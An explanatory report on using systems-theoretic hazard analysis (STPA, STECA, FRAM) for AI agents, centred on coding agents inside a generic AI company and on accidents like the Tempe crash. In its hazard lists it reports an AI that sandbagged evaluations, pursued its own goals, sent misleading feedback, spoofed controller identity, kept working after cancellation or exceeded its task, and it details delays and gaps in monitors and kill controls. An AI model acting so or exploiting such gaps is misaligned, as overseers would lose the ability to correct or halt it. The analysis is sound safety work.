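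Analysts can avoid the problem by using the two terms for functions rather than parts. The refund agent's table has a column for beliefs that must be true, and analysts can fill in such a column without examining the network's internals. For the insulin agent, they would write that a safe dose depends on the current glucose level and on how much insulin from the last dose is still active. They could then test whether the agent's doses change when only the amount of active insulin changes. If the doses stay the same, the agent is behaving as if it lacked the belief that active insulin matters.

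Agents built on language models keep part of their process model in plain text, in the context the model reads before each step. Doshi and colleagues point out the drawback that programs commonly add each tool's output to this context, where it can influence all later reasoning. The drawing of the refund agent shows the payment status and the customer's messages as separate arrows, but inside the agent both end up in the same text, and the model has to rely on learned behaviour to keep them apart.

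*RL-STPA* replaces the control structure with a list of mission phases, on the grounds that a learned policy cannot be decomposed into control elements. Its example is a simulated delivery drone in a forest, with three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The researchers trained the agent on the whole mission, then tested the phases separately and reported results for obstacle avoidance. With a single tree in the way, the drone succeeded every time in still air, 95% of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers traced most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

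These tests give an estimate of the conditions in which the learned behaviour breaks down, which a box-and-arrow drawing cannot. However, *RL-STPA* is too generous in calling the agent safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, where one flight in 20 failed. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres allowed, which the analysis lists as a hazard.

Dropping the control structure also has a drawback. A wind limit works only if a controller has a wind reading and the power to cancel the flight when the wind is too strong, and a list of mission phases doesn't show that controller. Analysts could keep both the control structure and the list of phases, and use the tests to fill in what they know about the "drone agent" box.

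### A list of causes, taken round the loop

Barrett and colleagues leave the control structure as it is and concentrate on step four, in which analysts write loss scenarios. They take a single loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and ask how the AI could cause trouble at each element. The answers form a table of prompts for analysts to use in that step.

Problems in controlling an AI system can begin with the overseers' control algorithm, which is STPA's term for how a controller decides what to do. An AI system can act faster than its overseers can respond, which forces them to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it. The organisation may depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Overseers may also relax a safeguard after a period in which nothing went wrong only by luck.

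A flaw in the process model means that the overseers have wrong beliefs about the AI. They may think it pursues the goal they intended when training gave it a slightly different one, and their tests may not reveal the difference. They may underestimate its abilities because it held back during evaluation, or overestimate them and give it work it cannot do. They may also fail to notice that conditions no longer match those it was trained for.

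The third element is the controlled process, which contains the AI. The AI may receive a correct command and not carry it out, perhaps because it ranks goals differently than its designers do or has goals of its own. The list also includes an AI that refuses because obeying would breach a safety constraint, so disobedience is not always the AI's fault. The last element is the channels between controller and process, where the AI could send misleading feedback or manipulate the check on who is giving it orders so that the real controller looks like an impostor.

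Barrett and colleagues apply the list to an invented case in which an intelligence agency has an AI agent read chat messages and flag bomb plots. Human overseers sample the flagged and unflagged messages and adjust the agent. In one scenario, they add a keyword to its instructions and the change disrupts its detection as a whole, because nobody can predict how an edit will interact with what the AI model has learned. This case also shows a third way to draw an alert. The AI and the intelligence officer who receives its flags are both part of the controlled process, and the overseers control both. For the sepsis alert, that would mean a hospital safety team supervising both the physician and the software.

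The list has a narrow scope. It covers operation only, and Barrett and colleagues set aside any arrangement in which the AI is itself the controller or assists a human one. That excludes the insulin agent and the compulsory version of the sepsis alert. They also leave out:

- the layers of management and regulation above the overseers, except for their effect on the safety constraints
- several AI agents that interact or collude
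- systems with no single controller, or with a mixed controller of people and AI
- people who set out to undermine control
- AI systems that improve themselves or alter their own training or architecture

An agent that is both controller and controlled process is the most awkward case for STPA, because it could change the control structure while it runs. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses control theory, the mathematics of feedback, to rank agents on five levels by how much of the control architecture they can decide at runtime. The levels range from agents with a fixed control law to agents that build control architectures and objectives as they run. The paper's analysis finds that more agency introduces delays from the agent's deliberation, switching between strategies that the agent triggers, and changes in structure, and that these affect one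 another. An STPA diagram can completely show an agent at the lowest level. For an agent at the highest level, it can show the permission to rebuild the structure and who can revoke it, but not the structure that will result.

### Tool calls as control actions

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are functions its developers have given it. A tool call that changes something outside the agent fits the definition of a control action, and the result it returns is feedback. The method of Doshi and colleagues is easy to restate in these terms, though they do not use them for tool calls. In their calendar agent, listing events is a request for feedback, and calls to the other two tools are control actions. The table below applies the UCA categories, except duration, to those two control actions.

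| Tool call | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change event | Two appointments still clash | The agent moves a meeting that had to stay where it was | The meeting moves after people have set out for it |
| Send email | A participant does not learn of the new time | The email reveals a private appointment | The email announces a change that the calendar then rejects |

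Doshi and colleagues, who start from the values of the people affected, reach two of these six cells: the private appointment and the participant who does not learn of the new time. They turn the resulting requirements into rules that software can check. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed immediately by one email to each participant. They also mention the danger of moving an important meeting, but neither rule prevents it. The omission is minor because they offer the rules only as examples, but working through the cells for "change event" would have led them to consider it.

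Doshi and colleagues' rules sort sequences of tool calls into four groups: those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those the user must confirm. To apply the rules, the software needs information about which data is private and which tools can send data out. They propose that tools carry labels with this information, in an extended version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They tested the rules on a formal model of the extended protocol, using a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were off, but found none when they were on, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. They had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls.

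In a control structure, that software would be a controller between the agent and its tools. The user who confirms an email would be another, above the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) draws such a structure for a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. It has five controllers: the language model, a layer of validators, a voting mechanism, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and an on-call engineer. One hazard is that the tool emails a report before validation errors are resolved. Drawing the controllers separately shows that the gate is the last controller that could stop such a report, whereas an analyst who drew the whole tool as a single box would tend to look for the cause in the language model.

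The calendar example also limits the earlier advice about the refund agent, which was to draw a series of calls as one control action. The privacy leak depends on the AI model reading the calendar before sending an email, and a single control action called "resolve conflict" would hide that order. It makes sense to group calls that always run in a fixed order, such as the steps of a payment, and to draw calls separately when the AI model chooses their order.

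### How much of STPA has to change

Rismani and colleagues conclude that the concepts and steps of STPA apply readily to AI systems but need targeted adaptations. Their adaptation, PHASE, changes all four steps. In the first, it widens the losses to include social harms such as loss of diversity or creativity, and draws boundaries around development and use. In the second, it allows roles to shift and adds datasets, filters and learning agents as boxes in the control structure. In the third, it sorts UCAs into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and failures of coordination. In the fourth, it adds loss scenarios in which an AI system's capabilities change after the analysis.

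Much of this was already possible with ordinary STPA, because the handbook defines losses and controllers broadly enough to cover social harms, teams and filters. The best evidence is the storyboard case, where Rismani and colleagues used the original procedure, unaltered, to look for social and ethical risks. They found 47 unsafe control actions across the three diagrams, many of them involving teams that set requirements too late or filters that removed too much. The lead author needed 10 to 12 hours for each diagram. Nobody ran both PHASE and ordinary STPA on the same system, so it is hard to measure what PHASE's changes add.

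Looser categories can also lead an analyst to settle on a fix too early. PHASE lists "the physician misunderstands the output" as a hazard of the sepsis alert. In the handbook's terms, this is a flaw in the physician's process model and belongs in step four as one possible cause of a wrong or late diagnosis. An analyst who enters it as a hazard in step one is likely to choose physician training before looking for other causes.

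The handbook offers the least help with the inside of a learned controller. Rismani and colleagues describe step four as highly effective in its original form, and their cases support this for scenarios about deadlines, missing feedback and misunderstandings. They list seven scenarios for the insulin device, five of which concern the glucose monitor, the pump and the other hardware. The two about the learning agent are that someone designed or trained the algorithm improperly and that someone designed the reward function improperly. Both are plausible, but neither identifies the circumstances in which the agent would give an overdose. An engineer could work that out from a conventional controller's code, but here the analysts would have to run the agent on many simulated patients, much as *RL-STPA* tests its drone in different winds.

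## A worked case: coding agents inside an AI company

Analysts outside an AI company usually cannot interview its staff or read its internal rules, so they have to build the control structure from what the company publishes. Four researchers did this in June 2026 for the coding agents that AI companies use on their own software. Their analysis, mentioned earlier, reduces such a company to three controllers. An earlier paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) and identified causes of harm that a less systematic search might miss.

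The 2026 analysis is about loss of control, which the researchers define as a company's inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to its code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. They wanted to know whether a hazard analysis of the whole organisation would find risks that tests of the AI model alone would not.

### A company assembled from documents

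The analysis describes a generic company. The researchers pieced it together from the safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (descriptions of an AI model and its test results) of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and from less formal sources such as blog posts and talks. The company's agents write and edit code, on tasks that range from a short exchange to a day's work. Advanced AI models monitor the agents' messages, tool calls and recorded reasoning. A filter discards most of what these monitors flag and summarises the rest, and a small team reviews some tens of cases a week. People also review the agents' code before it enters the shared codebase, and must approve any command that is not on a standing list.

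No real company works exactly like the one in this case. The delay of about 30 minutes before a person looks at a flagged session is OpenAI's figure, while the day-long tasks come from Anthropic. A finding that depends on both facts may not hold at either company. The researchers tell developers to check each finding against the controls actually in place at their own company. They also decline to rank the hazards, because nobody outside the companies has the operating data needed to estimate how likely or severe each one is.

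They had worried that public documents would contain too little detail for the exercise, but found enough to draw a plausible control structure. They did not need to adapt STPA.

### Three controllers and seven control actions

The three controllers are safety and security oversight, the software engineer who uses the agent, and the agent. At the bottom is the company's codebase. This sketch shows the control actions and leaves out the feedback:

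```
  Safety and security oversight
        |
        |                Software engineer
        |                       |
        | kill instance,        | kill instance,
        | replace output        | chat commands,
        |                       | change permissions
        v                       v
  +-----------------------------------------+
  |             AI coding agent             |
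  +-----------------------------------------+
                      |
                      | write code,
                      | execute shell commands
                      v
  +-----------------------------------------+
  |             Company codebase            |
  +-----------------------------------------+
```

Killing an instance means shutting down one running copy of the agent. "Replace output" means that oversight replaces the agent's response with one from a more trusted AI model. Shell commands are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, and the agent can use them to move files or start programs.

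Feedback goes up from the codebase to the agent and from the agent to the people above it. The engineer follows the agent in a chat window, where they can see whether it still responds. Oversight relies on the monitoring described above, so its information has usually passed through a monitor and a filter before a person reads it.

"Kill instance" counts as two control actions because two controllers can issue it, each for its own reasons. The engineer should stop an agent that no longer responds in the chat, and oversight should stop one that produces harmful output. If an agent answers politely while writing harmful code, the engineer may see no reason to act, and oversight may assume that the engineer is watching. The researchers' loss scenarios include this kind of mistake, in which each controller leaves a problem to another.

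They also describe the engineer as a controlled process, but none of the seven control actions is directed at the engineer. Oversight can stop the agent, but in this structure it cannot forbid an engineer from giving the agent a certain task or wide permissions. The UCA table therefore has no row for a missing or late rule about using agents.

### Losses and hazards

The six losses are the loss of:

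- intellectual property or proprietary information
- integrity in the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase

The researchers concentrate on the first and last of the six losses. All six are losses to the company, because the researchers treated developers and their executives as the stakeholders. Their definition of loss of control includes harm to society, but their list does not include injury to people outside the company. An analysis for a regulator would have to add that loss.

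The eight hazards are these, in shortened form:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its output goes into use without an effective independent check.
- Only automated components filter important monitoring data before people see it.
- The safeguards do not match what the AI model can do or how independently it works.
- The agent has a task beyond the range in which anyone has validated it.
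- The agent works faster than oversight can notice a problem and step in.
- The system under evaluation influences its own evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data.
- Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback.

The researchers derive three safety constraints from each hazard, 24 in all. One forbids the hazardous state, another requires the system to detect and leave it, and the third covers recovery after a loss.

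### Twenty-two unsafe control actions

The UCA table contains 22 entries. The examples below are abridged.

| Controller and control action | UCAs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: kill instance | 4 | The engineer stops the agent only after it has refused several commands |
| Engineer: chat commands | 4 | The engineer gives a correction after the agent has finished the task wrongly |
| Engineer: change permissions | 3 | The engineer leaves the agent with permissions it does not need |
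| Oversight: kill instance | 3 | Oversight stops the agent after it has produced harmful output |
| Oversight: replace output | 2 | Oversight lets harmful output through |
| Agent: write code | 4 | The agent goes on writing after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| Agent: execute shell commands | 2 | The agent runs commands that go beyond its task |

Half of the entries belong to the engineer, five to oversight and six to the agent. Evaluating the AI model alone could reveal at most the agent's six.

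The table has 28 cells, for seven control actions and four types of UCA, and the researchers filled 19. The other nine, which contain only a dash, are the seven duration cells and the timing cells for "replace output" and "execute shell commands". Some of these dashes are hard to justify. Oversight could replace a harmful output after another program has already used it, and the order of shell commands matters when one deletes a file that another was supposed to copy. Duration matters for permissions too, if an engineer widens them for one job and forgets to narrow them afterwards. The table partly covers that case under the failure to change permissions. For the other cases, it gives none of the written reasons that Eclipse asks for.

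Some of the traceability links are also imprecise. Of the 22 UCAs, 18 link to the hazard that the safeguards do not match the AI model's capabilities. One of these is stopping an agent that is working normally, which wastes time but doesn't weaken any safeguard. The researchers probably needed another hazard for cases like this, such as useful work being interrupted. Only one UCA links to the hazard that a system influences its own evaluation, because nobody in the drawing has a control action for setting evaluation criteria.

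### A stop command that comes too late

The researchers follow one hazard through all the steps: the safeguards do not match the AI model's actual capabilities or autonomy. They invert this hazard to get the first constraint, that the safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. A second constraint requires the system to detect any shortfall and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI model to what they can cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the AI model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the harm, and keep it halted until someone has validated the safeguards against the capabilities it showed.

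This constraint shows that the drawing is missing a control action. The engineer can restrict the agent by changing its permissions, but no controller can strengthen the safeguards. Leveson and Thomas's check that every controller has the control actions it needs would catch this omission.

In the researchers' example, the unsafe control action is that oversight gives the "kill instance" command too late, after the agent has produced dangerous or harmful output. The command is late because either the signal waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches oversight, or oversight knows that it should stop the agent but the company's decision procedure takes too long.

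Suppose an agent starts a three-hour task at nine o'clock and weakens a login check at 9:20. The monitor reads the session when it ends at noon, and a reviewer opens the case at 12:30. The reviewer needs a manager's approval to stop the agent and gets it at two. The feedback took three hours and ten minutes to arrive, and the approval took another hour and a half. Letting reviewers stop agents without approval would save only the hour and a half. To shorten the feedback delay, the company would have to monitor sessions while they run.

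No component failed in this example, but by two o'clock the agent had been finished for two hours, so there was no running instance to kill. The company needed to reverse the change, but "reverse" is not among the seven control actions, even though the documents on which the generic company is based mention it as a possible response to incidents. The drawing also omits the automatic classifiers that some companies use to block individual actions while an agent is working. Such a classifier could have acted at 9:20.

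The link from this UCA to its hazard needs some interpretation, because a late stop prolongs an existing mismatch between safeguards and capabilities rather than creating one. Prolonging the mismatch breaks the second constraint. The hazard that the agent works faster than oversight can respond seems a closer fit, but the researchers do not link it to this UCA. The constraint for that hazard suggests a different remedy, which is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight has caught up. In the invented example, the company would keep the changed login check out of use until the reviewer had seen it, so the time needed to reach a decision would matter much less.

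### From about 250 loss scenarios to about 30

For step four, the researchers used a procedure by Thomas to answer four questions about each UCA: why a controller might act unsafely when its feedback is correct, how bad feedback might mislead it, what might keep a correct command from reaching the controlled process, and why the process might not respond properly to a correct command it receives.

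A language model wrote about 250 candidate scenarios, roughly 11 for each UCA. The researchers report that all of them went through independent verification. They found the scenarios far too specific to work with for such a simple structure, so they had a separate instance of the language model sort them into general types. They put the number at about 30, though their table lists 35. Ten describe controllers that go wrong despite correct feedback, nine describe bad feedback, seven describe commands that fail on the way, and nine describe a process that responds badly.

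Some of the types would be easy to miss without the procedure. An engineer may withdraw a permission while the agent still holds a login credential issued under the old rules. Stopping an agent can also do damage, because the stop command may arrive after the agent has deleted the old version of something and before it has written the new one.

The analysis explains much more about how people could fail to stop harmful code than about why an agent would write it. Eleven of the 35 types link to oversight's failure to stop an agent that produces harmful output. Only one links to the agent writing code with vulnerabilities or backdoors. That type is over-trust, in which a controller has grown too confident in the process it controls, which for the agent is the codebase. Too much trust in existing code might explain why an agent copies a flaw from it, but would hardly explain a backdoor. The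 insulin study was similarly weak on what happens inside a learned controller.

At least one link looks misplaced. The scenario type in which harmless code creates a vulnerability when combined with existing code is linked to the agent's failure to write code, but it belongs with the writing of vulnerable code. The researchers warn that help from a language model can skew which scenarios an analysis considers, and they present the list as a set of candidates. A person also needs to check the links between scenarios and UCAs, since a wrong link can make a UCA look better explained than it is.

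### The levels above, and who is missing from them

The three-controller structure barely shows who decides how the company uses its agents. To examine this, the same researchers used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming developed in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson. STECA analyzes a concept of operations, an early description of how a system is supposed to operate, whereas traditional hazard analysis works best late in a project, when designs are detailed. According to *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (2015), which introduces the technique, STECA is meant to find potentially hazardous scenarios and undocumented assumptions.

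AI companies do not publish a concept of operations for their coding agents, so the researchers wrote one. They sorted their sources into four tiers:

1. safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards that companies have published
2. laws and regulations in force
3. research on how monitoring and agents work in practice
4. investigative reporting, whistleblowers' accounts and similar disclosures

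The researchers used only the first two tiers to describe the intended structure. They then derived requirements that the structure must meet to be coherent, and used the other two tiers to judge whether each requirement was "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown" in practice. Keeping the tiers apart prevents an analyst from using a newspaper report to fill in a responsibility that the company never assigned.

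Each row of the resulting table has a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. The researchers marked each element as explicitly stated, implied or absent. An element counted as implied if something in the sources presupposed it. If an element was necessary but no source specified it, they left the gap unfilled. The exception was standard industry practice, which they assumed was present even if no source mentioned it, because a company's silence about a universal practice is weak evidence that it doesn't follow it. They still asked who configures and audits each such practice.

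This gave 15 controllers (five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure, and six people or teams) and 21 rows of control relationships. The table below shows seven of those rows in shortened form.

| Control action | Controller | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Look for worrying behaviour in agents' sessions | First-stage monitor | The conversation, reasoning and tool calls |
| Approve or reject code changes | Human code reviewer | The change, an AI reviewer's comments and test results |
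| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | Absent |
| Maintain the policy on what the AI model may access | Absent | Absent |
| Assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use | Absent | Absent |
| Pause, restrict or reroute use of the AI model | Absent | Absent |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Absent | The incident itself |

The researchers counted about 50 gaps. The patterns in the gaps are more useful than the total, which is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the rows and which practices they assumed were in place.

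The last four control actions in the table have no named executor. Two of them correspond to duties under SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models. The first duty is to assess catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of such models and send the state quarterly summaries. The second is to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law places these duties on the company, but the public documents do not identify who inside it carries them out.

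In another pattern, the documents describe four mechanisms that enforce rules but not who writes those rules. Access control protects sensitive resources, a list determines which commands an agent may run without approval, automated tests flag code changes that would break security requirements, and a sandbox limits what the agent can reach. If an engineer added one harmless command to the list each week, code reviewers would see each addition separately, but nobody would be responsible for judging the whole list after a year. The missing owner of the access policy appears in both patterns, so together they contain fewer than eight separate gaps.

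The researchers also find that a named officer can widen deployment, by allowing temporary use before a full audit, while nobody has a stated power to narrow it. Another row of their table weakens this finding, because it gives the same officer authority over scaling decisions, which include restricting the scope of deployment. The remaining gap is still important, since no document in the analysis specifies who can pull back an AI model already in use when confidence in it drops.

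A few of the controllers are questionable. For example, the list includes employees who report worrying behaviour, but such a report is feedback, not a control action, just as a pilot's declaration of an emergency is. Counting employees as controllers does draw attention to a real omission, though, since no source mentions a channel for telling them what happened to their report.

### Why a public gap may not be a real one

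A company may have an owner for every policy without publishing the list. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the gaps as findings about the public record. In STECA's usual setting, such as a planned aircraft system, an engineer who finds an undocumented assumption can ask the planners about it, but an outsider studying an AI company's framework can only record it.

Some of the lack of public information follows from the law. According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 53 provides a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records act. A California Legislature analysis says that one change to the bill removed these internal-use assessments from public disclosure. Developers may also redact the documents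 they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

The researchers expect outsiders to be able to verify the risk assessments and summaries because the law requires these documents. SB 53 provides less openness than that, at least about the contents. But a company could publish which role is responsible for the summaries without revealing their contents.

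The framework that a company must publish has to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its risk processes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A general account of committees and reviews might meet this requirement without assigning responsibility for each control action. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a heading for defining responsibilities, so a more specific framework is at least conceivable. The researchers think a sufficiently detailed description of the control architecture could in principle close the gaps that STPA and STECA reveal.

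A public document that names a controller is also weak evidence of what happens in practice. The frameworks name an executive safety officer with authority over scaling decisions, but the researchers found no stated feedback channel for those decisions. Without good information, the officer could use that authority too late. Checking this would require reading the officer's actual reports, which an auditor with confidential access could do.

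### What three boxes hide

The STPA drawing has three controllers where the STECA table has 15. The box for safety and security oversight stands for a chain of people and software, probably including the monitors, the filter, the audit team, the incident responders and the executive safety officer. When an alert arrives late, the drawing cannot show which part of the chain delayed it. The drawing also hides a possible gap in reporting. An additional monitor reads old sessions, but the public sources do not say who receives its findings, so they may reach no one.

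The missing code reviewer is a bigger problem. In the drawing, the agent writes code straight into the codebase. The STECA table has an AI reviewer, automated tests and a human reviewer who can reject the change, but "approve change" is not one of the seven control actions in the STPA. The hazard that output goes into use without an independent check is therefore on the list, while the decision most likely to cause it has no row. With a reviewer in the drawing, the table could include these UCAs:

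- The reviewer approves a change that contains a vulnerability.
- The reviewer does not approve an urgent security fix.
- The reviewer approves a change before the monitor has finished with the session that produced it.

The STPA table has no separate entry for the problem of timing, but the researchers raise it using a third method, which also describes how safeguards can erode through ordinary use.

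A single "AI agent" box also can't show communication between agents. The public sources describe a research set-up in which several agents work in parallel and share code and findings. One agent's mistake could reach the others before any person sees it. An analyst would need at least two agent boxes, with an arrow between them, to show this.

The researchers ran their methods in parallel for practical reasons but recommend starting with STECA in future. An analyst who started with STECA could begin the STPA drawing with the 15 controllers and keep the reviewer and the agent in separate boxes.

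## How a control structure comes to differ from the system

Even a drawing that gave all 15 controllers their own boxes would describe the AI company only as it was on one date. Later, staff change jobs, permissions widen and a new AI model replaces the old one. Three kinds of mismatch can follow, and only one of them is an outdated control structure, which a new drawing would fix.

### Three mismatches

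The diagram may no longer match the system. Suppose the online shop gives its warehouse staff a button that orders the refund agent to pay as soon as a parcel comes back. Version 1 of the diagram doesn't include warehouse staff, so the analysts haven't considered what happens if staff press the button for the wrong parcel. Redrawing the diagram fixes the mismatch, provided the analysts then work through the new row in the table of unsafe control actions (UCAs).

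A controller's beliefs may no longer match what it controls. Suppose a customer has two chats open about the same order, and in both the agent reads that the refund is still unpaid. It pays the refund in one chat and, a minute later, pays it again in the other because it does not recheck the payment status. The drawing already has an arrow for payment status, so redrawing it would not help, but making the agent check again just before it pays would. People who control AI systems can also act on outdated beliefs. In one loss scenario for coding agents, the company's infrastructure moves a running agent to another machine, and the engineer sends the stop command to the old one.

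According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a process model can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong because feedback is missing, false or late, or because the controller updates the model incorrectly. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the steering software read an error message from another system as data about the rocket's position in the air, then sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles. An arrow for that message in a control structure would have been correct, because the message did arrive.

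Finally, the system may no longer work as its designers intended. The reviewer in the shop is supposed to decide whether each request above $200 is justified. Suppose the number of requests triples and the reviewer starts approving each one within seconds. Requests still go up to the reviewer and approvals still come down, so the diagram is accurate. The reviewer may also know that nobody is checking the refunds any more, so the problem need not involve a false belief. Redrawing the diagram would not restore the check, and it could make matters worse if the analysts changed the reviewer's responsibility to "approve requests promptly". The diagram would then match the practice while the shop continued to pay money it does not owe.

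One mismatch often leads to another. If the reviewer stops reading every request and the operations team doesn't know, the team may raise the refund limit in the false belief that every request is still being read.

### Asynchronous evolution

Leveson attributes many of these mismatches to what the researcher Leplat called asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not change to match. Engineers may design the change carefully but neglect its effects on the rest of the system. The term also covers a part that deteriorates while other parts continue to rely on it.

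The Ariane 5 is one of her examples. It flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4, but its engineers kept the older rocket's software for measuring position and movement. The new trajectory violated an assumption in that software, and the flight failed shortly after launch. In 1998, controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun, partly because nobody had told them about a change to a procedure for its gyroscopes.

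Sometimes the device stays the same and only its use changes. Engineers who analysed the hazards of implanted pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children, who might not lie quietly, so the analysis had to be reopened. Similarly, a company might test a chatbot with its own staff and then open it to the public.

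### Planned and unplanned change

Leveson separates changes that somebody decides on from changes that happen gradually without a decision, because they need different controls. A planned change has a date and an owner, so someone can evaluate its effect on safety before it happens. In one of her examples, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a reactor to repair a crack and put in a temporary pipe without a proper hazard analysis, and the plant exploded. The crack had resulted from an earlier modification.

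In Walkerton, a Canadian town whose water supply became contaminated, the planned change was to the control structure rather than to any pipe or pump. The government had privatised its water-testing laboratory without considering how this would affect feedback to the Ministry of the Environment. In a drawing of the system, the laboratory would have stayed in the same position, but the arrow from it to the ministry would have needed rechecking.

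Most industries already have procedures for managing planned changes. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, companies evidently often fail to enforce them, since so many accidents follow changes that nobody evaluated.

When a system changes without a plan, there is no set date for checking whether the control structure still matches it. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Controllers on a radar aircraft were supposed to track every aircraft in the no-fly zone. Over time, they had stopped handing helicopters over to one another as the helicopters entered and left the zone. They had also stopped using the coded destination names that helicopter pilots still sent. Nobody decided to stop tracking helicopters, but the controllers had adjusted their procedures to get their work done and were no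 longer following the rule that they must know where every aircraft was.

Some changes are hard to classify as deliberate or unplanned. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA regularly waived requirements for more than three thousand potentially critical failure modes, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. Somebody signed each waiver, but nobody decided on the total. The AI company's list of commands that agents may run without approval could grow in the same way.

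### From two operators to one: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

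Uber used to put two people in each test vehicle. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, followed the vehicle's path on a laptop and labelled anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. A new tablet had made tagging simpler, and the company told investigators that using one operator per vehicle let it run more vehicles.

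NTSB did not use STPA, but its account is detailed enough to sketch the change as a control structure:

```
  Until autumn 2017                             At the time of the crash

  Operator in     warnings     Event            Sole operator,
  driver's seat  <----------   tagger           who also tags
      |    ^                     ^                  |    ^
 take |    | view of             | view of     take |    | view of
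 over |    | road and            | road and    over |    | road and
      |    | car                 | car              |    | car
      v    |                     |                  v    |
  +-----------------------------------+         +------------------------+
  |      Automated test vehicle       |         | Automated test vehicle |
  +-----------------------------------+         +------------------------+
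```

Uber reassigned the tagging, but not the job of giving the warnings shown by the arrow marked "warnings". The NTSB points out that a second person in the car could notice a danger and act on it, and also reminded the driver of what the job required. The remaining operator was now alone and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Other parts of the system still depended on an attentive driver. Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Uber's system delayed hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, partly to give the operator time to take control. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the system would not brake hard to make it less severe. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings,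 and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's. The company had removed one of the two people watching the road without supervising the other more closely, which is an example of asynchronous evolution in a control structure.

This case includes all the mismatches described earlier. Any diagram drawn in the summer of 2017 would have been wrong by November, though the NTSB mentions no such diagram and says that Uber's group had no formal safety plan. The operator was not doing what the designers relied on her to do, and the company had little chance of finding out because hardly anyone watched the recordings. Redrawing the diagram would not by itself have changed how the operator worked or how closely she was monitored, but it might have prompted someone to ask who would notice if the sole operator stopped watching the road.

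The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB also found that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and added to the remaining operator's work. Investigators did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash, but they calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

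When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and gave the tagging back to the passenger. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. In the sketch, these changes restore the missing arrow and add another above it.

The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails. A company can therefore make its human oversight less effective just by improving the AI being overseen.

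### How ordinary work wears safeguards down

Uber's change came from a decision made on a specific date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looks for slower changes in its generic AI company, using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM describes a system as a set of activities, each of which depends on what others produce. Analysts use it to examine how ordinary variation in several activities at once could combine into a harmful result, even when no activity has failed.

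The model covers six activities. A developer works with the coding agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide what enters the codebase, and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions. In the background, one team provides the computers and another sets the policies. Most of the variation comes together in the decision to accept code, because that decision depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's explanation, the review rules and the monitor's risk score, which may arrive only after the code is in use.

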